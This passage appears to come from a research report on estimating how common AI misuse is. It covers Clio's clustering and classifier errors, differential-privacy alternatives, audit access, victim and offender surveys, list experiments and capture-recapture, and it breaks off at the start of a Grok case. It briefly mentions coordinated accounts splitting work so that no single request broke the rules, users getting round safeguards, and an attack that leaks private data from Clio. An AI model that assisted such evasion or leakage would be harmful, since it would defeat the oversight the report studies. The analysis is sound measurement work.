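For safety investigations, Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts.

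To look for errors in its classifiers, the team randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from autumn 2024. A model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each cluster of conversations, the researchers then compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the researchers examined the clusters where they differed.

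Some clusters had high scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes. In other clusters, they flagged harmless conversations, including advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

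Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's score as the truth for this comparison. Its agreement with human ratings on 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84) gives some support for this. But a scam letter that reads like an ordinary letter would probably get both a low score and no flag, and would end up in a cluster of ordinary letters. The comparison therefore reveals missed misuse only when the scoring model can recognise it.

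Clio produced more impressive results on coordinated accounts. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. A reviewer reading a random sample of separate conversations would probably have missed this scheme. Another cluster contained many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and a third case involved accounts that resold access to Claude.

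Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers against drawing strong conclusions from Clio's clusters about how common a harm is, partly because Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour and because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure prevalence, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

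The published results also leave out business customers, because they cover only the free and individual paid versions of Claude. Anthropic has run Clio on some API traffic for safety purposes. However, some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so it cannot sample that data later. These gaps could matter a good deal for large-scale fraud, which is likely to run through the API.

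Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a partial remedy in September, a system that stores business customers' data in cloud storage they control while still allowing Anthropic's safeguards to detect misuse. This could extend detection to customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their data. But estimating prevalence would also require permission to read a random sample of conversations that the system had not flagged.

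### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Clio protects privacy mainly by telling language models to leave out personal details and then checking whether they did. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations, and found that private information can still leak through these layered protections. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the real system, and outside testers it invited could not identify any users from the data it released. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that the outside test was demanding enough.

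Researchers at Google wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published result reveals little about whether any one conversation was in the data. Take two datasets that differ by a single conversation. For any set of possible results, the guarantee is that

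P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Urania adds noise when it places the cluster centres, counts the conversations in each cluster, and counts how often keywords from a fixed list apply. A model then writes each summary from the most common keywords alone. Because it never sees the conversations, it can't repeat private details from them.

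Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio had found. With the strongest, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. But the weakest setting offers little formal protection in the worst case, because its values of ε add up to about 17, and e¹⁷ is about 24 million.

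The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than everything a user has typed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Rare misuse seems an obvious candidate, because small clusters are the easiest to lose. Google has since applied Urania to real users' prompts in a study of image generation titled *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

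Noise distorts a simple count much less. With ε = 1, the standard method gives a count within about 3 of the true one 95% of the time. In the two-stage example, the 400 cases among high-scoring conversations would usually come out between 397 and 403, which hardly matters. The two cases among the rest could come out anywhere from −1 to 5. Because each stands for about 1,000 conversations, the estimate for that group could range from about −1,000 to 5,000 instead of being about 2,000.

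A provider that estimates prevalence intrudes on privacy more by reading conversations than by publishing the results. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would see about 1,000 containing such information, nearly all from people who had done nothing wrong. A model could read the conversations first and pass on only the suspicious ones, but people would still have to read some of the others to learn what the model misses.

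That intrusion seems justified if the sample is small, the reviewers work under strict controls, and the provider removes names first. No privacy-preserving summary can replace this review, because a summary can't show that the model that produced it missed a disguised fraud. Clio and Urania are more useful for suggesting what reviewers should look for.

### What social media companies publish

Social media companies have for years published rates of rule-breaking estimated from samples. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) defines "prevalence" as how often people viewed content that broke Facebook's rules. Facebook reports this separately from the amount of content it acted on, which depends on how much it detects.

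YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views and sends the videos to reviewers to produce the estimate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that it counts views because a video that stays up for more than a day but gets only 100 views may do less harm than one that reaches thousands of people in a few hours.

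Views are a poor unit for measuring chatbot misuse because usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply, and in a case of misuse that person is often the offender. A scammer can send one chatbot-written letter to 10,000 people who never see the conversation that produced it. An AI provider would do better to publish rates by conversation and by account, separately for each kind of misuse. It could still copy the practice of publishing a sampled rate every quarter alongside the number of enforcement actions.

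Outsiders with varying access have reviewed these figures. In 2019 a group of academics from fields including law and criminology assessed Facebook's measures. The group's chairs, Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University, mostly study criminal justice. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says the group found the measures reasonable and thought Facebook's method for checking its reviewers' accuracy was well designed "if executed as described". The group also asked for more transparency. Its members were paid, which Princeton SPIA (2019) calls standard for such boards.

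The condition "if executed as described" is important because a review of methods can establish that a company is using the right formula, but someone has to look at the labelled posts to find out whether the labels are right. The same limit applies to Barnett's 2021 assessment of YouTube's rate, which Google commissioned and funded. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and analysed summary data. Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) reports that he found the method "thoroughly sensible".

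Meta, Facebook's parent company, later hired the accounting firm EY to assess its enforcement figures. According to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), the company selected EY in November 2020, testing ran from October 2021 to March 2022, and the results came out in May 2022. An AI provider that replaces its models and classifiers every few months would probably have changed its system before an audit that long ended.

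### What an outside auditor would need

Anthropic has partly opened its logs to outside researchers. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups chose their own questions. Anthropic could review their work only to check its accuracy and to look for risks to users' privacy, Anthropic's confidential information, and details that could help people break its rules.

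But the research groups never saw the Claude conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic also withheld or edited categories that described how users got around its safeguards, though these made up less than 5% of each study.

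This arrangement suits research on how people use a chatbot, but it would not let an outsider verify a misuse rate. The police inspectors who found unrecorded crimes in England and Wales had to compare individual reports with the crime records. For AI misuse, an auditor would need comparable access:

- a breakdown of all traffic by product, including the traffic that contracts or retention rules put out of reach
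- control over the random draw, so that the provider can't choose which conversations the auditor sees
- the conversations themselves, with names removed, including ones that no classifier flagged
- the classifiers' versions and thresholds, and the written rules that reviewers follow
- the right to publish the rate and its margin of error, subject only to checks for privacy and security

The auditor could work on the provider's premises and take away only totals, which would limit the risk of leaks. The auditor would still have to read mostly unflagged conversations. Suppose an auditor rereads 3,000 of these that the provider's reviewers had judged harmless and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, the reviewers could still be missing misuse in up to 0.1% of such conversations. In the two-stage example, that would be nearly 10,000 cases, five times as many as the provider had estimated.

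## Surveys of victims and of people who misuse AI

Surveys can reach misuse on systems that keep no logs. If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate with an app on his own phone, an auditor with full access to a provider's logs would still miss it. The classmate may well know about the picture, because somebody sent it to her or showed it to her friends, and an interviewer can ask her. Surveys work best for sexual deepfakes, which are images or videos made or altered with AI to show a real person naked or in a sexual act.

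### How many people say they are victims

*Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. The figure is old by now, and it depends on what counts as being a victim. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) gives a figure of 1.2% for people who said that someone had created such an image of them. The 2.2% presumably also includes sharing and threats.

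Young people report higher rates. Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Among the teenagers, 6% said they had been direct victims and 10% said they knew a victim. Only 31% of the teenagers had heard the term "deepfake nudes", so a question that used it without an explanation would have confused most of them.

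The widest survey of children is UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026). In 2024 and 2025, researchers asked about 9,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in nine countries whether anyone had used AI in the past year to create sexual images or videos of them. The share who said yes ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia and averaged 2%. Scaled up to the whole population, this comes to about 1.1 million children. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), an earlier statement from the same project, gave 1.2 million for 11 countries.

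These totals are imprecise because each country's survey covered only about 1,000 children. Montenegro's rate of 0.4% represents around four children. Brazil accounts for 45% of the 1.1 million, and its rate of 3% is based on about 30 children. Even for a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Brazil would run from about 1.9% to 4.1%, or from 320,000 to 680,000 children.

A survey can instead ask about a known harm first and about AI afterwards. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 whether anyone had shared a sexual image of them without consent, or whether an adult had made sexual requests to them online. It also measured whether AI was involved. According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary of the study on an Australian MP's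 website, AI was involved in 26% of the image-sharing cases.

The 26% is probably based on few people. In a 2021 national survey, 7.6% of young Australians said that someone had shared such an image of them. If the rate was the same in 2026, the sample contained about 144 victims, and AI was involved for about 37 of them. The 95% confidence interval would then be 19% to 33%.

### How few cases reach an official record

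Across the 21 countries in the wider UNICEF study, fewer than 1% of cases of online sexual abuse were reported to the police, a social worker or a helpline. In more than 40% of cases, the child told nobody. These figures cover all kinds of online sexual abuse, and the researchers do not give separate figures for deepfakes.

In the Australian study, 13.2% of victims told someone in authority, a category that includes teachers, doctors and counsellors. A larger share, 18.7%, told an AI chatbot, so providers' logs do contain some accounts of abuse, in the form of victims' requests for help. Umbach and colleagues surveyed adult victims of image-based abuse and found that 38.8% had reported it, including to online platforms, and 30.9% had told no one.

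UK figures allow a rough comparison between a survey rate and an official count. Under-18s in the UK can ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed through Report Remove (Internet Watch Foundation, *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*). According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the service received 397 reports in 2025 about images that the child believed were fake. The UK has nearly five million people aged 12 to 17. If 0.4% of them had been victims that year, the lowest rate in the nine UNICEF countries, there would have been about 19,000 victims, or nearly 50 for every report.

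The gap is so wide that the count is a poor guide to trends, even though the UK was not one of the nine countries and a child whose picture circulates only in a private chat may see no point in a removal service. Report Remove received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, more than double the pace of 2025. If the share of victims who report rose from 2% to 4%, that could double the count without any increase in deepfakes.

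### What victims forget or cannot know

People forget some events and misdate others, for example by reporting something from two years ago when asked about the past year. For rare offences, mistaken reports matter more than forgotten events. Suppose 2% of children are victims and all of them say so, while 1% of the others say yes by mistake because they misread the question or clicked carelessly. Among 10,000 children, there would be 200 true reports and 98 false ones, so about a third of the apparent victims would not be victims.

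Other errors make the estimate too low. UNICEF Innocenti warns that children may not know such images of them exist, because an offender can make one from an ordinary photograph without contacting the child.

Victims who do know about an image may be wrong about how it was made. A young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF's interviewers that she had received a picture with her head on another person's body. Someone could have made it with an AI tool or with ordinary photo-editing software. The Report Remove figures include both kinds of image. Cubitt and colleagues defined AI broadly for their respondents, with examples ranging from ChatGPT to the writing aid Grammarly and the photo app FaceApp, so their 26% may include some light retouching. A victim may also find it easier to say that a real picture is fake.

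Official analysts can't always correct such mistakes. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation labels abuse images as AI-generated if they contain obvious flaws or if the victim says they are fake. As image tools produce fewer visible flaws, the label will depend more on what the victim says.

AI's role is much harder to identify in fraud. National surveys such as the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) cover fraud and scams, but the target of a romance scam usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages.

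Let a be the share of frauds in which the offender used AI. Let d be the chance that a victim of such a fraud says AI was involved, and g the chance that a victim of an ordinary fraud says so. The share of victims who report AI is then

a·d + (1 − a)·g.

If victims can't tell the difference, d equals g, and the formula reduces to g for any value of a. The survey would then measure only how readily people suspect AI. A year of news stories about cloned voices could double g, and the survey would show twice as much AI fraud even if a hadn't changed.

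### What offenders admit

Offenders are a better source than victims for building a test set because only the offenders know which prompts they typed, but it is hard to get them to answer honestly.

In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 1.8% of respondents admitted some offence involving deepfake pornography and 2.2% said they were victims. The gap was much wider for threats to share intimate images. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) reports that 14.5% of 16,693 people said they had been victims of such threats and 4.8% admitted making them.

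Neither comparison measures how honestly people answered. One person can threaten several others, and gangs that extort money this way are unlikely to be on a survey panel. With deepfakes, many victims never learn of the image, and some makers choose celebrities, who are not in the sample. A population in which 2.2% are victims and 1.8% admit offending could still contain many offenders who did not admit it.

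Surveys can avoid asking people to confess by asking what others have done. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* describes a 2023 survey of 1,040 minors, in which 11% believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Another 10% chose "prefer not to say". But dozens of respondents from the same year group could be thinking of the same boy, so the 11% can't be converted into a number of offenders.

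People conceal even fairly innocent uses of AI. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly said they hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some closed the tab or dimmed the screen, and one usually shifted the tab over when a professor walked behind. Anonymity seems to help. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of surveyed students admitted anonymously to cheating with AI-generated code, but only one of the 15 students invited to an interview accepted. (Some of the other 14 may simply have been busy.)

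*Underreporting of AI use* compared what 338 university students said about their own AI use with what they said about other students' use, and found a significant gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, while 90% thought the average student did.

This is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because if 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, and all 338 could have said so without contradicting the 60%. The answers about frequency are more informative. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that students most often reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while their median answer for others was four to five days. Students may have understated their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both.

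### List experiments

Some survey methods let people admit something without the interviewer learning who admitted it. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them. Because the groups are alike on average, the difference between their mean counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

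Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. The harmless statements covered topics such as getting a top mark or planning to take a summer course, and the sensitive one was about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT. The mean count was 1.821 in the group that saw only the harmless statements and 2.058 in the group that also saw the sensitive one, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, 9.6% said they had.

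The 14-point gap is large but uncertain, with a standard error of 7 points and a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 28 points. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.8 points, compared with about 1.4 for the direct question. To match that precision, Nguyen and Goto would have needed about 22,000 students in the two groups instead of 924.

The method's estimates are noisy for small subgroups. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in the later years had cheated, 43 points higher than the rate among women in the first two years. This implies a rate of about −10% for women in the first two years, which is impossible.

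The list experiment and the direct question gave similar estimates of how many students *intended* to cheat with ChatGPT (21.6% and 22.5%), which is harder to reconcile with widespread concealment. When asked directly, more than twice as many students admitted planning to cheat as admitted having cheated. Perhaps students are more willing to admit a plan because universities can't punish it.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) made the method more precise by averaging the results from two lists, which reduces noise. They surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a site for paid studies. About 2,000 of them answered both lists, only one of which contained the sensitive statement, "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." The other 504 were asked directly whether they had done this.

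| Behaviour | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese students who had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| Vietnamese students who intended to | 22.5% | 21.6% |
| Prolific workers who had used AI on a study | 11.3% | 14.2% |

The difference among Prolific workers is not statistically significant, so of the three comparisons, only the one on past cheating gives clear evidence that people hide their AI use when asked directly. It is also the only one about something that could get a respondent expelled, so concealment may well grow with the penalty. If so, people who commit fraud or make deepfakes of classmates probably conceal more, but these studies did not cover either group.

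Other researchers have used indirect methods on larger or more recent groups of students. Newton used a modified list experiment to estimate that 22% of the British students he surveyed had cheated in 2023/24. Igor Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 American students in spring 2024, and estimated that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. The figure was 26% among daily users. Chirikov told Kapoor that the numbers are conservative, since students had to recognise that their use was not allowed. Indirect questions make it safer for students to admit cheating, but still miss those who don't realise that they cheated.

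Most of this cheating breaks a university's rules rather than the AI provider's. The studies therefore provide evidence about how people answer questions about AI, but little evidence about the amount of misuse in either sense.

### Letting a die answer

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to language models, traces the idea behind them to the randomised response technique that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one common version, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. The respondent must say yes after rolling a one and no after rolling a six, and answers truthfully after any other roll. A yes doesn't prove that the true answer is yes, because the die may have required it.

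If π is the true share of people who have done the thing in question, the expected share of yes answers is

λ = 1/6 + (4/6)π,

and the estimate of π is (λ − 1/6) / (4/6). Suppose 20% of 1,000 respondents say yes. The estimate is then (0.20 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 5%. Of the 200 people who said yes, about 167 had to because of the die, and only about 33 were answering the question.

The standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) / 0.667, or 1.9 percentage points. It would have been 0.7 points if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. The die design needs about 7,600 respondents to match the precision of 1,000 honest direct answers, so it is worth using only if the direct answers would be badly wrong.

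The formula also assumes that respondents follow the instructions for their die roll. If nobody has done what the survey asks about, but 5% of respondents ignore the instructions and say yes or no at random, the share of yes answers would be 18.3% instead of 16.7%, and the estimate would be 2.5% instead of zero. For a behaviour as rare as making deepfakes, that error could exceed the true rate. Other respondents refuse to say yes even when the die roll requires it. If the true rate is 5% and a tenth of respondents always say no, the estimate falls to 2%.

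Validation studies, in which researchers know the right answers, suggest that these problems are real. In Germany, Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer interviewed people convicted of an offence and asked about the conviction. Only about six in ten admitted it, with or without randomised response. Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann let people cheat in an online dice game and later asked them about it. The design with forced answers did no better than a direct question. A newer variant, the crosswise model, got more cheats to confess but also produced a sizeable number of confessions from people who had played fairly.

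Höglinger and Jann's result undermines many researchers' assumption that people hide bad behaviour but never invent it, and that a higher estimate is therefore a better one. The 23.7% from Vietnam is not necessarily closer to the truth than the 9.6%, because a student who picks a number carelessly from a longer list will tend to pick a higher one.

*Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) used randomised response to estimate unauthorised AI use in exams among 498 students at a European university. With 498 respondents, the die design described here would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points if the true rate were 5%.

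### Checking answers against chat histories

Sehgal and colleagues came close to a validation study for hidden AI use. They had ChatGPT histories that Prolific workers had donated for an earlier project, and they asked the same workers for records of the studies they had completed. This gave them 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and 712,930 submissions. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to a worker's answers during a study.

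Among workers who used ChatGPT weekly, 68.4% had used AI on a study at least once. These weekly users were about 63% of the workers surveyed, so the share of all workers who had done so would be at least 43%. The list experiment gave 14.2%.

The donors had more experience with ChatGPT than the other group of workers, and more of them were American. The language model also makes mistakes, and one wrong label is enough to move a worker from "never" to "at least once". It agreed with a human reader on 88 of 100 sampled submissions. Still, the gap is so large that the survey probably missed many people.

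Concealment may not be the main reason, since donors may have forgotten using ChatGPT. The average donor had completed about 1,750 studies, and ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of submissions. Someone who asked it about a single question three years ago could honestly answer no. List experiments and dice remove the fear of confessing, but they don't help people remember.

The histories also show that a count of offenders can be misleading, since 5% of the workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. If deepfakes or scam letters are as concentrated, a survey that finds 1.8% of people have ever made one is weak evidence of how many exist, and the sample may not include the few heaviest offenders.

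### Which misuse surveys can measure

Asking victims directly works for misuse that is fairly common and that victims notice, such as sexual deepfakes that circulate at school. Asking offenders directly works only if many of them see little risk in answering. Indirect questions reduce that risk but work only for behaviour that is even more common. With about 2,000 respondents, Sehgal and colleagues' estimate from a list experiment had a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the true rate were 1.8%, 95% of such estimates would fall between about −3% and 6%. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take more than 40,000 respondents.

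Surveys cannot reliably measure the rarest and most serious misuse. Suppose 100 people in a country of 250 million adults use AI to work on a biological weapon. A random sample of 16,000 adults has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. If one respondent in 1,000 ticked the wrong box, the survey would also record about 16 false reports of weapons work. A larger sample would not solve this, because the number of false reports would grow with it.

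Surveys miss state hackers for other reasons. The hackers have orders to keep quiet, and their targets are often companies and ministries, which household surveys leave out. An organisation that discovers a break-in has the same problem as the fraud victim, because it may find the malware without learning whether a model helped to write it.

### Asking about the prompts

A question such as "Have you ever used AI to make a sexual image of someone you know?" gives a rate, but a test set needs to know what people asked for and how. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) is a useful model for such questions, although its subject is mostly harmless. The researchers asked 180 users about occasions when they had hidden their use of a chatbot, and 112 said they had done so. For each occasion, participants gave the name of the service, the specific task, and whom they wanted to keep it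 from. This produced 125 usable cases. A survey of misuse would have to go further and ask, about the most recent occasion:

- which tool the person used, and whether it ran on a company's service or on their own computer
- what they typed first, as near to word for word as they can manage, or pasted from their history
- whether they stated the real purpose, gave a false one or gave none
- whether the tool refused, and whether they then reworded the request, split it up or changed tools
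- how many messages they sent, and how many of those would have looked harmless to a stranger

Few people will remember the exact wording of their prompts, so chat histories pasted into the survey would be much better evidence than their memories. Because those histories would also be written confessions, researchers would need to remove names immediately and be able to promise that no court could obtain the answers.

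Indirect methods make this harder because they hide who has done what. In a list experiment, the researchers don't know which respondents have misused AI, so they can't ask those people a follow-up question. They could instead put the detail into the sensitive statement. One group would see "I have asked an AI tool for a nude image of someone I know", and another would see the same statement with "and it refused" at the end. Comparing the estimates would show roughly how often tools refuse. But each statement needs thousands of respondents, and the comparison would be even noisier than the two estimates.

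Asking where the tool ran could help estimate the share of misuse that takes place outside the providers' logs, which download counts and scans of open servers cannot do. In a survey the size of the ten-country one, about 290 people (1.8%) would admit to a deepfake offence. If 40% of them said they had used a tool on their own computer, the 95% margin of error would be about six points either way. The result would be a share of offenders rather than of images, and it would cover only deepfakes and only people willing to admit making them. The survey would also tend to miss professional fraudsters who run their own models, because they have no reason to respond.

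## Estimating hidden misuse from overlapping lists and visible outputs

A professional fraudster who ignores surveys may still have accounts banned by two AI companies. If the companies compare lists of banned actors (the people or gangs behind one or more accounts), they can use the overlap to roughly estimate how many actors both missed. The fraudster also has to send the letters and images to other people, so researchers can sample those outputs without seeing the prompts.

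### A total from two incomplete lists

Suppose company A bans 600 actors in a year, company B bans 400, and 60 are on both lists. B has then caught 10% of the actors on A's list. If B also caught 10% of everyone else, its 400 bans are a tenth of the total, so there are 4,000 actors. The two companies have seen 940 of them. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ actors with m in common, the estimate is

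N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, which biologists have long used to count fish. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) notes that Quetelet recommended the idea for population censuses, then abandoned it when a critic questioned its assumptions.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 120 actors on both lists, the estimate falls to 2,000, and with 30 it rises to 8,000. Chance alone would move it less. If all the assumptions hold, the 95% range for the original example is about 3,100 to 4,900. The next table shows what happens when an assumption fails. The numbers are invented, and the true total is 4,000 in every row.

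| What goes wrong | On A's list | On B's list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 60 | 4,000 |
| A tips off B about 60 actors B would have missed | 600 | 460 | 120 | 2,300 |
| A quarter of the actors are careless, and both companies catch them nine times as often as the rest | 600 | 400 | 140 | 1,700 |
| Three-quarters of the actors use only one of the two services | 600 | 400 | 38 | 6,300 |
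| The companies fail to match 20 of the shared actors | 600 | 400 | 40 | 6,000 |
| A also bans 150 innocent users | 750 | 400 | 60 | 5,000 |

If companies exchange tips, or if some actors are more careless than others, the lists are not independent and the estimate is too low. Differences in carelessness are harder to remove, because companies can stop exchanging tips for a while but can't make all actors equally easy to catch. Binette and Steorts prove that, in a standard model of such differences between people, an estimate from two lists is always too low.

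Loyalty to one service and poor matching have the opposite effect. Poor matching seems likely here because a gang can use a different name, phone number and payment card with each company. The opposing errors could partly cancel out, but the lists alone wouldn't show whether they had.

The method also assumes a stable population. If A bans an actor in March, the actor may open an account with B in April, which increases the overlap, or give up, which reduces it. Bernard Silverman, a statistician who has used the method to count victims of modern slavery, faces a similar problem in current work on online child abuse. He explains in *Modern Slavery Research* that the internet addresses in abuse reports drop in and out of use, sometimes because someone has detected or blocked them. He and Rowland Seymour are developing a version of the method that allows for this.

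Finally, every actor must have some chance of appearing on a list. If another 20,000 actors used only models on their own computers, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 4,000.

### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The best-known recent use of overlapping lists to estimate a hidden crime is an official estimate that Britain had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery in 2013. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) explains the work to a wider audience, and the government used the figure in the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The lists came from local authorities, police forces, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies, charities and the public. The lists contained 2,744 potential victims, of whom 221 (8.1%) appeared on more than one list after the researchers combined the two law-enforcement lists.

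With more than two lists, statisticians can see whether two agencies share more victims than chance would suggest and adjust for it. But they still have to make an assumption about how victims on no list relate to those on at least one. Binette and Steorts stress that statisticians can't test this assumption with any data, because the victims on no list are missing from the data.

The strongest criticism came from Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. They reproduced one version of the official calculation, which starts with a simple model and adds links between lists one at a time. It gives 11,313 victims, with a 95% range of 9,889 to 13,063. When they started with a complicated model and removed links instead, an equally standard procedure, the same data gave 5,552 victims, with a non-overlapping range of 4,407 to 7,485.

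Whitehead and colleagues also generated 10,000 artificial datasets in which they knew the number of unseen victims. The official procedure's 95% ranges contained the right number only 39% of the time. Its average estimate was 12,193, when the true number was 8,432.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues replied to this criticism in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). Silverman had already conceded in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible models produce rather different estimates, and he proposed a method that he found more stable.

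Binette and Steorts tested estimation methods on cases where the answer was known. For example, the local authorities' list had 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists, and the researchers tried to estimate the 94 from the pattern among the 40. They ran 11 such tests on data from three countries, and the best method's 95% ranges contained the right number about 90% of the time. That is encouraging, but everyone in these tests was on at least one list, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method estimates the number of people whom every agency missed. They also found that a very slight change to one setting raised the top of the range for the UK from 15,000 to 30,000.

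The data therefore provide much better support for the claim that agencies missed thousands of victims than for a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000. An estimate of AI misuse would probably be even less reliable, because an actor on a ban list may be a dozen accounts that somebody has guessed belong together, whereas a trafficking victim is one person.

Whitehead and colleagues suggest instead tracking the number of observed victims over time, while allowing for known changes in detection. For AI, that would mean tracking the number of bans, but outsiders seldom know when a provider's detection has changed.

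### What AI companies share

Some AI companies share information about threats, but apparently not in a form that would allow such an estimate. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director, Meserole (2026). The members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement as covering threats, worrying capabilities, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models. None of these descriptions mentions a matched list of banned actors.

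A closer model exists for child sexual exploitation. Lantern, a programme of the industry group Tech Coalition, lets companies share signals about accounts and content with each other. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts 31 participating companies, three of them financial institutions, and nearly a million signals shared in 2025. Those signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts. OpenAI has a seat on the Coalition's board, and Stability AI, which makes image models, is a member. However, not all Coalition members have to take part in Lantern.

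Each successful Lantern signal puts an actor on a second list, as in the row of the table where A tips off B. This helps catch offenders but makes Lantern awkward for counting them. Whitehead and colleagues made the same objection about anti-slavery agencies, which would naturally start to collaborate once they compared lists.

Companies could avoid this problem by recording which bans followed a tip and leaving those out of the second company's list. They could give a neutral party scrambled versions of phone numbers and payment details, along with the date and reason for each ban. That party would match actors across the lists and publish only the counts. The result would still exclude anyone who uses only private models, but it would be the first estimate of how many actors of known kinds go undetected by several large providers.

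### Counting the images Grok posted

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok has a public account on X, so the requests and the resulting images were public. Researchers could therefore sample a large volume of AI output without the provider's help, which they can rarely do.

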